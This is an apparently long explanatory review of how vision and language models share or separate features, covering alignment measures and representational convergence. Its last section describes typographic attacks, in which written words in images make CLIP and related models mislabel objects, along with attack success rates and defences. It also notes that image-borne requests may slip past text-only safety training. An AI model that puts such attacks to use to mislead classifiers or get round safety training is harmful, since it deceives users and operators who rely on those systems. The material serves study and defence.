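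After training, the researchers dropped the text side and fitted a linear classifier to the image features. On all eight datasets, this classifier was 0.35 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than one fitted to features from a network trained only on images.

In another version, one classifier learned from labelled photographs and labelled texts about the same classes. With one photograph per class, average accuracy on nine datasets rose from 45.5% to 51.4%. Text about unrelated subjects did not improve accuracy, so extra training data alone does not explain the gain. But this version is weaker evidence about unmatched data, because the class labels link the two modalities and the classifier started from the average text embedding for each class.

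The researchers also looked for multimodal units, using 690 clips from television shows and the line spoken in each. They measured how each unit's activation for a clip correlated with its activation for the matching line. Several units had higher correlations than any unit in an untrained network, and the correlations grew during training. Shared weights can therefore produce units that respond similarly to matching images and text, even if the network never receives them as a pair. It is less clear what these units represent, because a clip and its line also share a show and a speaker, and a unit that tracks the show could produce the same correlation. The researchers did not switch the units off to test what they do.

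Gupta and colleagues explain the gains with a linear model, in which images and texts are noisy measurements of the same underlying quantities. Suppose there is only one such quantity, with $n_X$ images and $n_Y$ texts that measure it with noise variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$. The variance of the best estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n_X/\sigma_X^2 + n_Y/\sigma_Y^2}$$

With 100 images and a noise variance of 1, the variance of the estimate is 0.01. Adding 100 texts with a noise variance of 4 lowers it to 0.008, even though none of the texts is paired with an image. If the images contain no information about some quantity, another image does not improve the estimate of it, but a single text that measures it does.

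However, the theory assumes we already know how each measurement depends on the underlying quantities. A network has to learn this, and without paired examples it can learn it only from the overall shape of the two datasets. The theorem shows how much a network can gain once its modalities are aligned, but not why they would align. Text is more useful when the encoders are already aligned. On photographs of pets, one image was worth about 1,034 words with separately trained image and text encoders, and about 228 words with CLIP's encoders.

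### Content that only one modality carries

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found on artificial data that unique information lowers alignment. They repeated the test with pictures and captions from Wikipedia, deleting some of the characters in the captions or replacing some of the pixels with noise. The highest alignment between separately trained vision and language models again fell as the damage increased. This result is harder to interpret than the one on artificial data, because deleting characters also misspells words, which could disrupt a language model even where a reader can still work out the meaning.

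They also found that better-aligned encoders performed better when the modalities carried mostly the same information, but this relationship did not hold when most of the information was unique to each modality. More sharing therefore does not always mean a better model.

Separately trained encoders can keep their unique information. A contrastive loss puts pressure on them to discard it. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, distinguish captions that omit an attribute from captions that alter it. If the caption for a picture of a large black cat is "a red cat", it omits the size and alters the colour. They study an idealised loss that makes matching embeddings close and spreads each modality's embeddings out:

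$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - g(y)\rVert \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f(x)) + H(g(y))\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ are the embeddings of an image and its caption, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out the embeddings are. At the minimum, the embeddings depend only on attributes that the captions neither omit nor alter.

If a caption never mentions the cat's size, its embedding is the same whether the cat is large or small. An image embedding that changed with size could not match it in both cases. An encoder that ignores size avoids this mismatch and can still spread its embeddings out using the remaining attributes. The result holds even when attributes are correlated, although a classifier could then guess the size from another attribute, such as breed.

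In the proof, an attribute is lost completely even if captions alter it only occasionally, and the set of omitted attributes is the same for every caption. CLIP's training objective need not have the same minimum as the one in the proof. If one caption in ten mentions rain, encoding rain helps CLIP match those captions. The theory is therefore better for predicting which attributes are at risk than how much of each one survives.

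Incomplete captions can remove features from image embeddings, as well as contributing to the gap between image and text embeddings. Cai and colleagues point out that losing features is sometimes useful, because an encoder that ignores lighting or artistic style will work better when these change.

### Separate weights for text and images

Sharing should save weights when two modalities need the same later computation. Researchers can test whether large models benefit from sharing by giving each modality its own weights and comparing the loss with that of a model that shares them.

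*Mixture-of-Transformers* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) separates nearly the whole transformer by modality. Text tokens and image tokens have their own feed-forward layers, attention matrices and normalisation, and interact only when attention compares all the tokens in a sequence. Each token still uses the same amount of computation as in an ordinary transformer. At 7 billion parameters per token, the separated model matched the ordinary one with 55.8% of the training compute. With speech added as a third modality, it reached comparable results on speech with 37.2% of the compute.

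The separated model also has more parameters in total, but this does not fully explain its improvement. A control model, a mixture-of-experts with four experts per layer, had even more parameters but did worse than the separated model, especially on images and speech.

Most of the benefit came from separating the feed-forward layers. Separating the attention matrices as well saved about a further third of the compute for images and a tenth for text, while separating the normalisation made almost no difference. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found that separate feed-forward layers help. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 15.93 to 15.13, and image generation improved slightly. Both versions of the model used 1.5 billion parameters per token, but separating the layers raised the total to 2.3 billion.

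Sharing weights harms performance on some modalities more than others. In a smaller model with text, images and speech, Liang and colleagues merged the weights of two modalities at a time. Merging images with speech made performance on speech worse but kept most of the improvement that separate weights had given on images. Merging text with images removed the improvement for both. When images had a different training objective from text, separate weights greatly improved performance on images but barely improved it on text.

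These results seem to conflict with those of Shukor and colleagues, who trained 457 models and found that a single transformer for all modalities reached about the same loss as a design with a separate vision encoder. The results differ because a vision encoder uses some of the available compute, so the rest of the model must be smaller or train on less data, whereas separate weights for each modality add parameters without adding computation. Together, the studies suggest that modality-specific weights help when they require no extra compute, and make little difference when they take compute from the rest of the model.

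None of this shows how many features the models share. When a text token looks for relevant image patches, attention computes

$$(W_Q^{\text{text}} x_i)\cdot(W_K^{\text{image}} x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is the activation at the text token, $x_j$ is the activation at the image patch, and the matrices $W$ turn them into a query and a key. With a single key matrix for both modalities, a photograph of Spider-Man and his typed name must both contain something that this matrix maps to a suitable key. With separate matrices, the two could use entirely different directions. Separation therefore removes one reason to share directions, but the model may still use the same ones.

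Sharing every weight doesn't guarantee shared directions either. Liang and colleagues studied an ordinary transformer that used the same weights for all tokens. Its text, image and speech activations formed separate clusters in each of the four layers they plotted, including the first and the last. As with CLIP's modality gap, a constant offset between modalities could produce such clusters by itself.

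### What experts specialise in when training decides

In a mixture-of-experts model with a learned router, the amount of sharing can depend on training. The router has no built-in rule for treating modalities differently, so it may learn to send text and images to the same experts or to different ones.

In a model with eight experts per layer, Shukor and colleagues scored each expert by the share $p$ of its tokens that were text:

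$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

An expert scores 0 if it receives equal amounts of text and images, 0.53 if the split is 90–10, and 1 if it receives only one modality. The average score was highest in the early layers, fell in the middle layers and rose again in the last layers. Learned routing gave a lower loss than a fixed rule that sent images to one set of experts and text to another, which suggests that some sharing was useful.

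Other models show a similar pattern. *MoEMB* (2026) reports that in an embedding model with 256 experts per layer, the separation between input types fades with depth and returns at the final layer. Photographs and videos used largely the same experts, while document pages and typed text each used a different set. The model therefore processes an image of a page differently from a photograph, although both are pixels. Tong and colleagues found mostly text experts in the early layers and more vision and mixed experts in later ones. A survey, *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), notes that experts in a model called Aria also came to process mostly one modality, without any rule requiring it.

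Saying that experts "specialise" can exaggerate how far a model separates images from text. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B equal numbers of image patches and text tokens and recorded which experts processed them. The distribution of experts by share of text had two peaks, with 462 experts receiving at most 5% of their tokens from text and 433 receiving 60 to 65%. Many image experts therefore processed almost only image patches, but image patches also made up more than a third of a typical text expert's tokens. Gemma 4 also had two peaks, while Kimi-VL had something closer to one.

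Meaning also affects the routing. The model sent pictures of jellyfish and sea slugs to similar experts, even though the two look different. But across 19,900 pairs of object classes, the correlation between distance in meaning and overlap in experts was only −0.38, so most of the variation in overlap has other causes.

Another test covered subjects that appear in both images and text. The router stores a list of numbers for each expert and picks the experts whose lists have the largest dot products with a token's activation. Marsili and colleagues converted these lists into scores over the vocabulary and found 23 experts in one layer whose top words were medical. Medical datasets used this group more than other datasets did, for both image patches and typed text. This is fairly direct evidence that the router treats some medical content alike in both forms, but the result is an average over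 the group, so some of these experts may respond mainly to medical images and others mainly to medical text.

Routing shows which weights process a token, but image and text tokens sent to different experts can still share features, because different weights can write the same direction, as with the separate circuits in the previous section. Tokens sent to the same expert may also use separate features, since an expert contains many units, and some may serve only images and others only text.

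### When shared units harm one modality

Chaudhuri and colleagues blame sharing for modality collapse, in which a fusion network ignores one of its modalities. They argue that noise from one modality shares units with useful features of another. They tested this on hospital records, which combine several kinds of data about each patient. They compared the ignored modality's encoder with an identical encoder that also learned to predict the label directly. The encoder trained only through the fusion network did worse, and the gap grew with the number of modalities. Some gap was inevitable, because only the other encoder was trained directly on the label. The growth fits their theory, but it also fits simple competition, in which each added modality leaves less error for the others to correct.

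When the researchers forced the network to give the neglected modality more weight, the rank of the combined representation dropped sharply, to below that of the single encoder. It did not drop this way after they used the two remedies described earlier to make the encoders' outputs more alike.

The stronger remedy also improved predictions when parts of a patient's record were missing. The model's AUC for predicting death (the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived) rose from 0.824 to 0.853, and its AUC for predicting readmission rose from 0.678 to 0.703.

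### Adding images before or after learning language

Most adapter models learn language first and images later. A model that learns both from the start could in principle form shared features before its text features have settled. Several studies compare these two approaches, but they measure the models' performance rather than their features.

Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, trained models of 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters and added images at different times, always with a pretrained image encoder. They fitted a formula in which each kind of training token contributes to progress at its own rate. A text token was worth only 0.013 caption tokens for predicting captions, but 1.34 web-document tokens for predicting web documents that mix paragraphs with images. A caption token was worth 0.44 text tokens for predicting text.

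Text transferred well to documents that resemble ordinary text but hardly at all to captions. Web captions are short and oddly written, so part of the caption loss measures how well a model has learned their style. Poor transfer to captions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that images and text share few features.

With the same total data, adding images from the start gave a lower text loss, while adding them late gave a lower caption loss. The caption advantage of adding images late shrank with the square root of model size, so it would be a quarter as large in a model 16 times the size. The text disadvantage did not shrink. Adding the same images later also concentrates them at the end of training, so the lower caption loss may reflect what the model learned last. The lower caption loss did not lead to better results on vision benchmarks.

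Shukor and colleagues reached a compatible result by starting some models from a language model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. This gave those models a large head start on text and mixed documents but only a small one on captions. Models trained from scratch caught up on captions within 100 billion multimodal tokens, but could need up to a trillion to catch up on text and mixed documents.

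Training on more text can improve visual question answering, even if it does little for captions. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) kept the amount of image data fixed and added up to four times as much text. After the same fine-tuning, results improved on all four groups of visual benchmarks, most of all on those that test knowledge or reading. Answering these questions requires more than recognising what is in the picture, so text can help with the steps after recognition.

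The same work argues against adding images late. When images were added later, the model's vision components changed less and the model relied more on what it had learned from language, which the paper calls "vision laziness". However, *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (2025) added images to a 1-billion-parameter model after 80% of its text training, and found that vision results improved while text accuracy was maintained. Training on images alone at that stage harmed both. These findings are compatible, since adding images late can be better than never adding them and still worse than adding them early.

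### Visual ability learned from text

Some of what a model needs for images can come from text alone. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained sixteen language models of 3 billion parameters, each on a different kind of text, such as code, mathematics or writing about food. They then connected each model to the same image encoder and used the same visual data for fine-tuning, so differences between the results must come from the text.

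The models that did best on spatial questions and counting had been trained on reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on descriptions of the visible world, such as writing about art and food. Adding more reasoning text kept improving visual reasoning, while the benefit of adding visual descriptions soon levelled off. Perception depended more on the image encoder and the fine-tuning data. Models thus seem to learn much of the computation that follows recognition from text, but less of the recognition itself.

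This is only indirect evidence for shared features. The image encoder was trained on captioned images, so its output was already related to language. The fine-tuning also changed the language model. Models can also answer some visual questions without using the image, a shortcut that Han and colleagues examine. A model that is better at answering from the question alone would score higher without any shared feature.

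Experiments with frozen weights avoid some of these problems. GPT-J, discussed earlier, could caption images although its weights were trained only on text. Gupta and colleagues copied the transformer layers of BERT, a language model, into an image classifier and trained new input layers for the pixels. This classifier did better on ImageNet than one that started from random weights, even when the copied layers stayed frozen. Frozen random layers are a weak baseline, but the result shows that computations learned from text can be useful for images without matched captions.

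### The evidence for each condition

| Condition varied | Effect on sharing | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unmatched images and text pass through shared weights | More units respond alike to both | Weak: correlations on one dataset |
| More information is unique to one modality | Less alignment | Strong on artificial data, moderate on real captions, but only for separate encoders |
| Captions omit or alter attributes | Those attributes drop out of the joint space | Moderate: a proof for an idealised loss |
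| Each modality has its own weights | Fewer shared weights, unknown effect on features | Strong for lower loss, none for features |
| Training decides the routing | Separate experts in early layers, more shared ones deeper in the network | Moderate: several models agree, but only on routing |
| Noisy modalities compete for few directions | More shared units that mix unrelated features | Moderate: theory and hospital records |
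| Images come early instead of late | Unknown, because studies measured only performance | Moderate for text loss, mixed for vision |
| The language model learns from text alone first | Images reuse some of its computations | Moderate: frozen models show reuse, but not how much |

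## Do models trained separately on images and text arrive at the same geometry?

GPT-J was trained only on text, yet it could caption photographs when a single linear layer connected it to an image encoder. One possible explanation is that models trained separately on images and text already arrange their representations in a similar way, because both kinds of data describe the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this similarity grows as models improve, and that networks with different training objectives, data and modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality.

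### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. First, the more tasks a model must perform, the fewer representations can support them all. Second, if one representation is best, a larger network is more likely to find it, because it can compute more functions. Third, when many solutions fit the data, training tends to favour simple ones, as it does within a single network. All three would make larger and more capable models more alike, so we can't tell from a trend with model size which of them is responsible.

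They also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one text. A contrastive model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. At its optimum, the embeddings $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ of two observations satisfy

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together. If Spider-Man and New York each appear 1% of the time and appear together 0.1% of the time, they co-occur ten times as often as chance would predict, and the logarithm is 2.3. These probabilities are the same for images and text in the idealised world, so the dot products are too, apart from the constants. Two sets of points with the same dot products can still differ by a rotation or reflection, so even this ideal case does not put an image and its text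 in the same place.

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that this explains real models. Embeddings have at most a few thousand dimensions, which may be too few to reproduce the co-occurrence statistics of billions of items. The optimum also changes when a model learns its temperature, as CLIP does. It is also unclear why the formula should apply to language models.

### Counting shared neighbours

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues take $n$ images with captions. For each item $i$, they find the $k$ images nearest to its image in the vision model, $S_i^{\text{image}}$, and the $k$ captions nearest to its caption in the language model, $S_i^{\text{text}}$. The score is the average overlap:

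$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_i^{\text{image}} \cap S_i^{\text{text}}|}{k}$$

Suppose there are six items, three masked characters and three animals. The table shows the characters, with the nearest neighbour listed first.

| Item | Two nearest images | Two nearest captions | Score at $k=2$ | Score at $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | Deadpool, Batman | Batman, Deadpool | 1 | 0 |
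| Deadpool | Spider-Man, Batman | Spider-Man, Batman | 1 | 1 |
| Batman | Spider-Man, Deadpool | Spider-Man, Deadpool | 1 | 1 |

If the animals follow the same pattern, the overall score is 1 at $k=2$ and 0.67 at $k=1$. Using $k=2$ tests only whether both models separate characters from animals. Using $k=1$ shows that the vision model places Spider-Man closest to another character in a red mask, while the language model places him closest to another famous superhero.

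Adding items has a similar effect to lowering $k$. If we add Peter Parker in ordinary clothes, his caption may become the nearest to Spider-Man's, even though his image isn't among the two nearest to Spider-Man's. Spider-Man's score at $k=2$ then falls to 0.5.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia with $k=10$, and reported the best score across all pairs of layers. More capable language models aligned better with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. This means an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours were shared, whereas chance would give about 0.1 out of ten. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

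They had first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items and equals 1 when two spaces differ only by rotation and uniform scaling. CKA showed only a very weak trend. They argued that it is too strict because it also depends on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

### Scores that rise with model size by chance

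In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that larger models can score higher on similarity even when their representations are unrelated. With a fixed number of items, the score expected by chance on CKA, a common similarity measure, rises with the number of dimensions. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score expected by chance.

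Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. For example, a small model with a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35 has a calibrated score of 0.08. A large model with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.57 has one of 0.07, so its apparent advantage disappears.

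Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

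The negative result for CKA may depend on data preprocessing. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that with Huh and colleagues' preprocessing, calibrated CKA still trends in the same direction as language models get larger, at both a middle layer and the last layer. It therefore treats global convergence as an open question.

### Larger galleries and looser pairing

The positive result for neighbours has a different weakness, which is that ten neighbours among 1,024 items are about 1% of the collection and may be too broad a group to test fine structure. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

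| Neighbours counted | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 10$ | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| $k = 1$ | 0.058 | 0.001 |

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means only about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. Pairs of models within one modality still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure itself does not force scores towards zero. The score for images and text was also stable when $k$ was kept at 1% of the collection.

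These results suggest that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. In a large collection, a photo of a car may be closest to a photo of another car in the same pose, while its caption is closest to one describing the same model of car in any pose. Koepke and colleagues found similar declines for text with video and text with audio, using collections of up to 100,000 items.

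Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions improved agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, after which it levelled off. Rankings of all item pairs by distance correlated only 51 to 58% as strongly between vision and language models as between two vision models. Language models agreed closely with one another about the order within each class, so the fine structure is consistent within a modality and not just noise.

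Real images and captions also do not pair one to one, since one picture can have many good descriptions. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image, and another with 12 generated images for each caption. Adding more captions or images lowered the score, even when any caption of the right image counted as a match. This is weaker evidence that the models disagree, because extra captions of one picture crowd out its other neighbours, and a version of the measure that adjusts $k$ to the local density stayed stable.

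### Where alignment appears, and with which captions

Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models no longer follow the original trend. Their alignment with vision levels off while their scores on reasoning benchmarks keep rising. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue that the captions are part of the reason.

Researchers scored 21 language models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and measured how closely each model aligned with the vision model DINOv3. The correlation between MMLU score and alignment was 0.46 on short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI, a dataset with detailed human-written captions. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length, so length is not the main reason for the stronger trend. But DOCCI also has different pictures, so the comparison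 doesn't isolate caption quality. Adding errors to the DOCCI captions would test the effect of quality directly.

The trend also depends on the ability being measured. Alignment on DOCCI correlated with performance on science questions (0.73), but not significantly with performance on mathematics problems. All these tests used 1,024 items and ten neighbours, so their results are compatible with Koepke and colleagues' claim that the agreement is coarse.

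Herbst and colleagues found that the alignment appeared mainly in later layers and peaked at 0.143 on the Wikipedia data, between layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. The final layers were never the best match. About 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment, although the language models' layers had between 1,536 and 5,120.

Two models of the same modality scored about 0.5. On COCO and DOCCI, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on matched images and captions. The measure compares images with images and captions with captions, which CLIP's loss never does, so CLIP's training need not raise its score.

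### Shared attributes as the common structure

Bangachev and colleagues suggest that the models share a list of which objects have which attributes. They start from the linear representation hypothesis and add noise. If the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two objects depends mostly on the attributes they have in common.

This would explain why two models can agree on which things are neighbours even when their distances differ. Suppose a horse shares two attributes with a donkey (having hooves and carrying people) and one with a ship (carrying people). If a vision model gives both attributes a strength of 1, the horse's dot product is 2 with the donkey and 1 with the ship. If a language model gives hooves a strength of only 0.5, the dot products are 1.25 and 1. The donkey is closer to the horse in both models, but the margin is 1 in the vision model and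 0.25 in the language model.

To test the idea, the researchers trained a separate SAE on each of 30 sets of embeddings and compared neighbours using the SAE activations. Alignment was usually higher than with the original embeddings, especially between modalities. However, they discarded SAE features that were active on more than 10% of items, and removing such common components might raise alignment by itself.

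Subtracting each model's average embedding also raised alignment for every pair of models. A large constant component makes all items look alike, so removing it makes their differences stand out. The higher alignment for frequent words, described earlier, fits the noise term in the paper's model. That trend also held among single-token words alone and among words of a single part of speech.

### Is language the point of convergence?

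Neighbour overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot show whether vision models are moving towards language models or the reverse. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, propose that language is the endpoint. Their evidence comes from a directional measure that starts from an item, finds its ten nearest captions, and checks whether any of those captions has the original item among its ten nearest images. The reverse test uses images first, then captions.

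Across 22 vision models and 29 language models, the success rate was 0.577 when the search began with captions and 0.566 when it began with images. The difference was small but went in the same direction in 83% of model pairs. It was larger, at 0.030, when language models were paired with models of three-dimensional shapes.

This is weak evidence that language attracts other representations. In the researchers' simulations, a difference in how tightly the two spaces cluster was enough to produce the effect. The largest difference, 0.046, was between three-dimensional shapes and images, with no language involved. The researchers also compared only finished models, so they did not observe movement in either direction during training. Language models agreed with one another more than vision models did, but their training data may also have been more similar.

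### A match up to a rotation

Some training methods lead to the same geometry, at least in theory. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study encoders that learn to give related inputs similar embeddings while keeping the embeddings spread out. If one encoder learns from pairs of images, another learns from pairs of texts, and both sets of pairs link the same states of the world, then the encoders are solving the same problem in different coordinates. If that problem's solution is unique up to rotation, the two encoders' embeddings must match up to rotation.

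Two captions of one scene make a good training pair because they share little except the scene. Two parts of one document also share an author's choice of words, which no image contains. The researchers trained a text encoder with 109 million parameters on texts that accompany web images. It reached a neighbour overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model 660 times larger. However, knowing which captions describe the same scene may already give the encoder some indirect information from the images.

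The theorem does not determine which rotation connects the two spaces. In a space with $k$ dimensions, $k$ matched pairs are generally enough to find it. The averages and correlations of unmatched data are not enough, because in these embeddings they look the same after any rotation. But finer details of the two shapes can reveal the rotation. Aligning the text encoder with a vision model without any matched pairs put the right label among the top five for 64% of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes.

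An intervention shows that such a match can affect what a model does. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) estimated the direction in each model that most increases the model's tendency to produce a given word. They used 1,446 words to fit a rotation that maps these directions from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, to the image patches of Qwen3-VL-2B. They then subtracted Llama's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result, and added it to the image patches of a dog photograph. Qwen3-VL answered that the photograph showed an elephant, although neither "dog" nor "elephant" was among the words used to fit the rotation.

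The method also worked with image classifiers that had never received text, although their class labels still reflect human categories. The tests used common kinds of object, so the results are consistent with the evidence that finer details differ.

### What a common geometry implies for one model

Similar geometry helps explain why a small layer can connect two separately trained models. It may also let a jointly trained network line up unmatched images and texts, which would help explain the gains in the experiments described earlier.

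Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that a shared geometry does not show that models have found a fundamental level of reality, since people produced all the data under human conditions. The source of the similarity matters less here, because a network could exploit the common structure whether it comes from reality itself or from how people produced the data.

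But a common geometry doesn't show that one network will use the same directions for both modalities. In the earlier example, the typed names form the same triangle as the photographs, rotated by 90 degrees. Every concept has the same neighbours in both forms, yet a detector built on photographs fails on names.

It is even less certain that the models share units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of identical small networks from different random starting weights. The two networks represented many of the same features but distributed them differently across their units. Superposition can also make networks with identical features look less alike than networks that share only some, as Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, so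 low similarity doesn't prove that the features differ.

The coarse similarity between separately trained models suggests that a joint model could most easily merge features for broad categories. Image and text models already separate horses from ships in fairly similar ways. Their representations match much less closely on which two horses are most alike, so a joint model has less common structure to use for distinctions within a category.

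## What do shared and separate features mean for attacks across modalities?

Sharing a feature between two forms of input can make a model easier to attack, and so can keeping the forms separate. If the printed word "iPod" and a photograph of an iPod activate the same feature, the model can mistake the word for the object. Safety training on text may not work on a dangerous request in a picture if the request does not activate the features that make the model refuse the typed version.

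### From a unit to a wrong label

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP assigned higher confidence to this answer than to the one it gave without the paper. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack, in which readable text in an image changes the label a model gives the image.

OpenAI linked one such error to unit 1330 in CLIP's image encoder, a finance unit that responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$". Dollar signs on a picture of a dog activated the unit, and the model classified the dog as a piggy bank.

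A linear classifier shows how a unit can lead to a wrong label. It gives each class $c$ a score

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of unit $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the weight that the class puts on that unit, and $b_c$ is a constant. Goh and colleagues trained a version that used only three units per class on average, so that they could inspect every weight.

Suppose a classifier's score for "poodle" is twice the value of a dog unit, and its score for "piggy bank" is twice the value of a finance unit. A photograph of a poodle might set the dog unit to 3 and the finance unit to 0, giving scores of 6 and 0. If adding dollar signs to the photograph raises the finance unit to 4, "piggy bank" scores 8 and the classifier chooses it over "poodle", which still scores 6. The classifier receives only the finance unit's value, which could have come from a china pig or from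 a dollar sign.

Goh and colleagues found some of their attack words by looking for units that respond to both an object and text. They then added each word to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing 7 to 8% of the pixels. With "trash" added, the model classified 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. It classified 46.5% as Siamese cats with "meow" added, and 36.4% as piggy banks with "$$$" added.

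The units predicted which words would work, which suggests that the units contribute to the errors, but the researchers changed only the images and not the units. The classifier they attacked was also far more accurate than the three-unit version, so it probably drew on many other units. Holding the finance unit at its normal value while leaving the dollar signs in the picture would show how much of the error that unit causes.

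Whether a typographic error shows that written words and photographs share features depends on where the labels come from. The classifier in this test learned its classes from photographs, and few photographs of Siamese cats contain the word "meow", so the word must activate some of the same directions as the cats do. When CLIP instead compares an image with typed labels, the word "taxi" in the image can match the typed label "taxi" even if neither shares a feature with photographs of taxis.

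### Handwritten notes and newer models

Most later tests use typed labels, but for *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. They made a control version of each image by covering the word with the colour of the note. The models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note.

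Across 99 dual encoders, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average when the word was visible. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of these encoders and for several models that generate text.

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 |
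| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

The LLaVA models use the first encoder in the table, yet LLaVA-1.6 34B identified the object correctly far more often than that encoder alone. So the encoder's output still contained enough information to identify the object, even when its final embedding was closer to the word on the note. An adapter model can recover that information because it receives a vector for each image patch instead of one embedding for the whole image.

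### Attention heads that carry written words

In CLIP's transformer encoders, an extra position called the class token collects information from the image patches, and its final activation becomes the image's embedding. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes on this token at every layer to identify the pictured object and the word written over it. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes identified the word more than 99% of the time.

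To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers ranked heads by how much of their attention went to the part of the image with text. They then went down the ranking, switching off a head's contribution to the class token if this reduced typographic errors. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one percentage point. This selected 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest.

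In another intervention, the researchers varied the share of the class token's attention in these heads that went to the token itself rather than to the image patches. The attack weakened as that share increased. In their example, the probability of the correct label for a firearm with "banana" written on it rose from 3.2% to 75.4%. This is causal evidence that the heads carry the misleading word into the embedding.

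Switching off the heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text by 17 to 22 points and lowered it on ordinary ImageNet photographs by less than one point. In a CLIP model adapted to diagnose skin lesions, misleading text cut accuracy on one melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the defence brought it back to 81.4%.

The defence mainly weakens a model's ability to read. When models had to choose the right word from a short list, one model's accuracy fell from about 66% to 36%, and the losses across models and lists ranged from 8 to 30 percentage points. The defence therefore stops much of the information about a word from reaching the features that the word may share with the object it names, rather than separating the two.

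Hufe and colleagues tested a simpler defence on the attacked ImageNet photographs, running a text detector on each image and blurring whatever it found. This worked better than switching off heads at all five model sizes. In the second-largest model, accuracy was 79.6% with blurring and 68.8% with the heads switched off. However, blurring has to run on every image, while the heads only have to be switched off once.

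Other defences do not change the heads. *Defense-Prefix*, for example, learns an extra token to put before each class name, and *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features in the image encoder.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, locate the heads without testing them one at a time. They draw random directions in a head's output space and calculate how the output along each direction would change if the head paid slightly more attention to a given patch:

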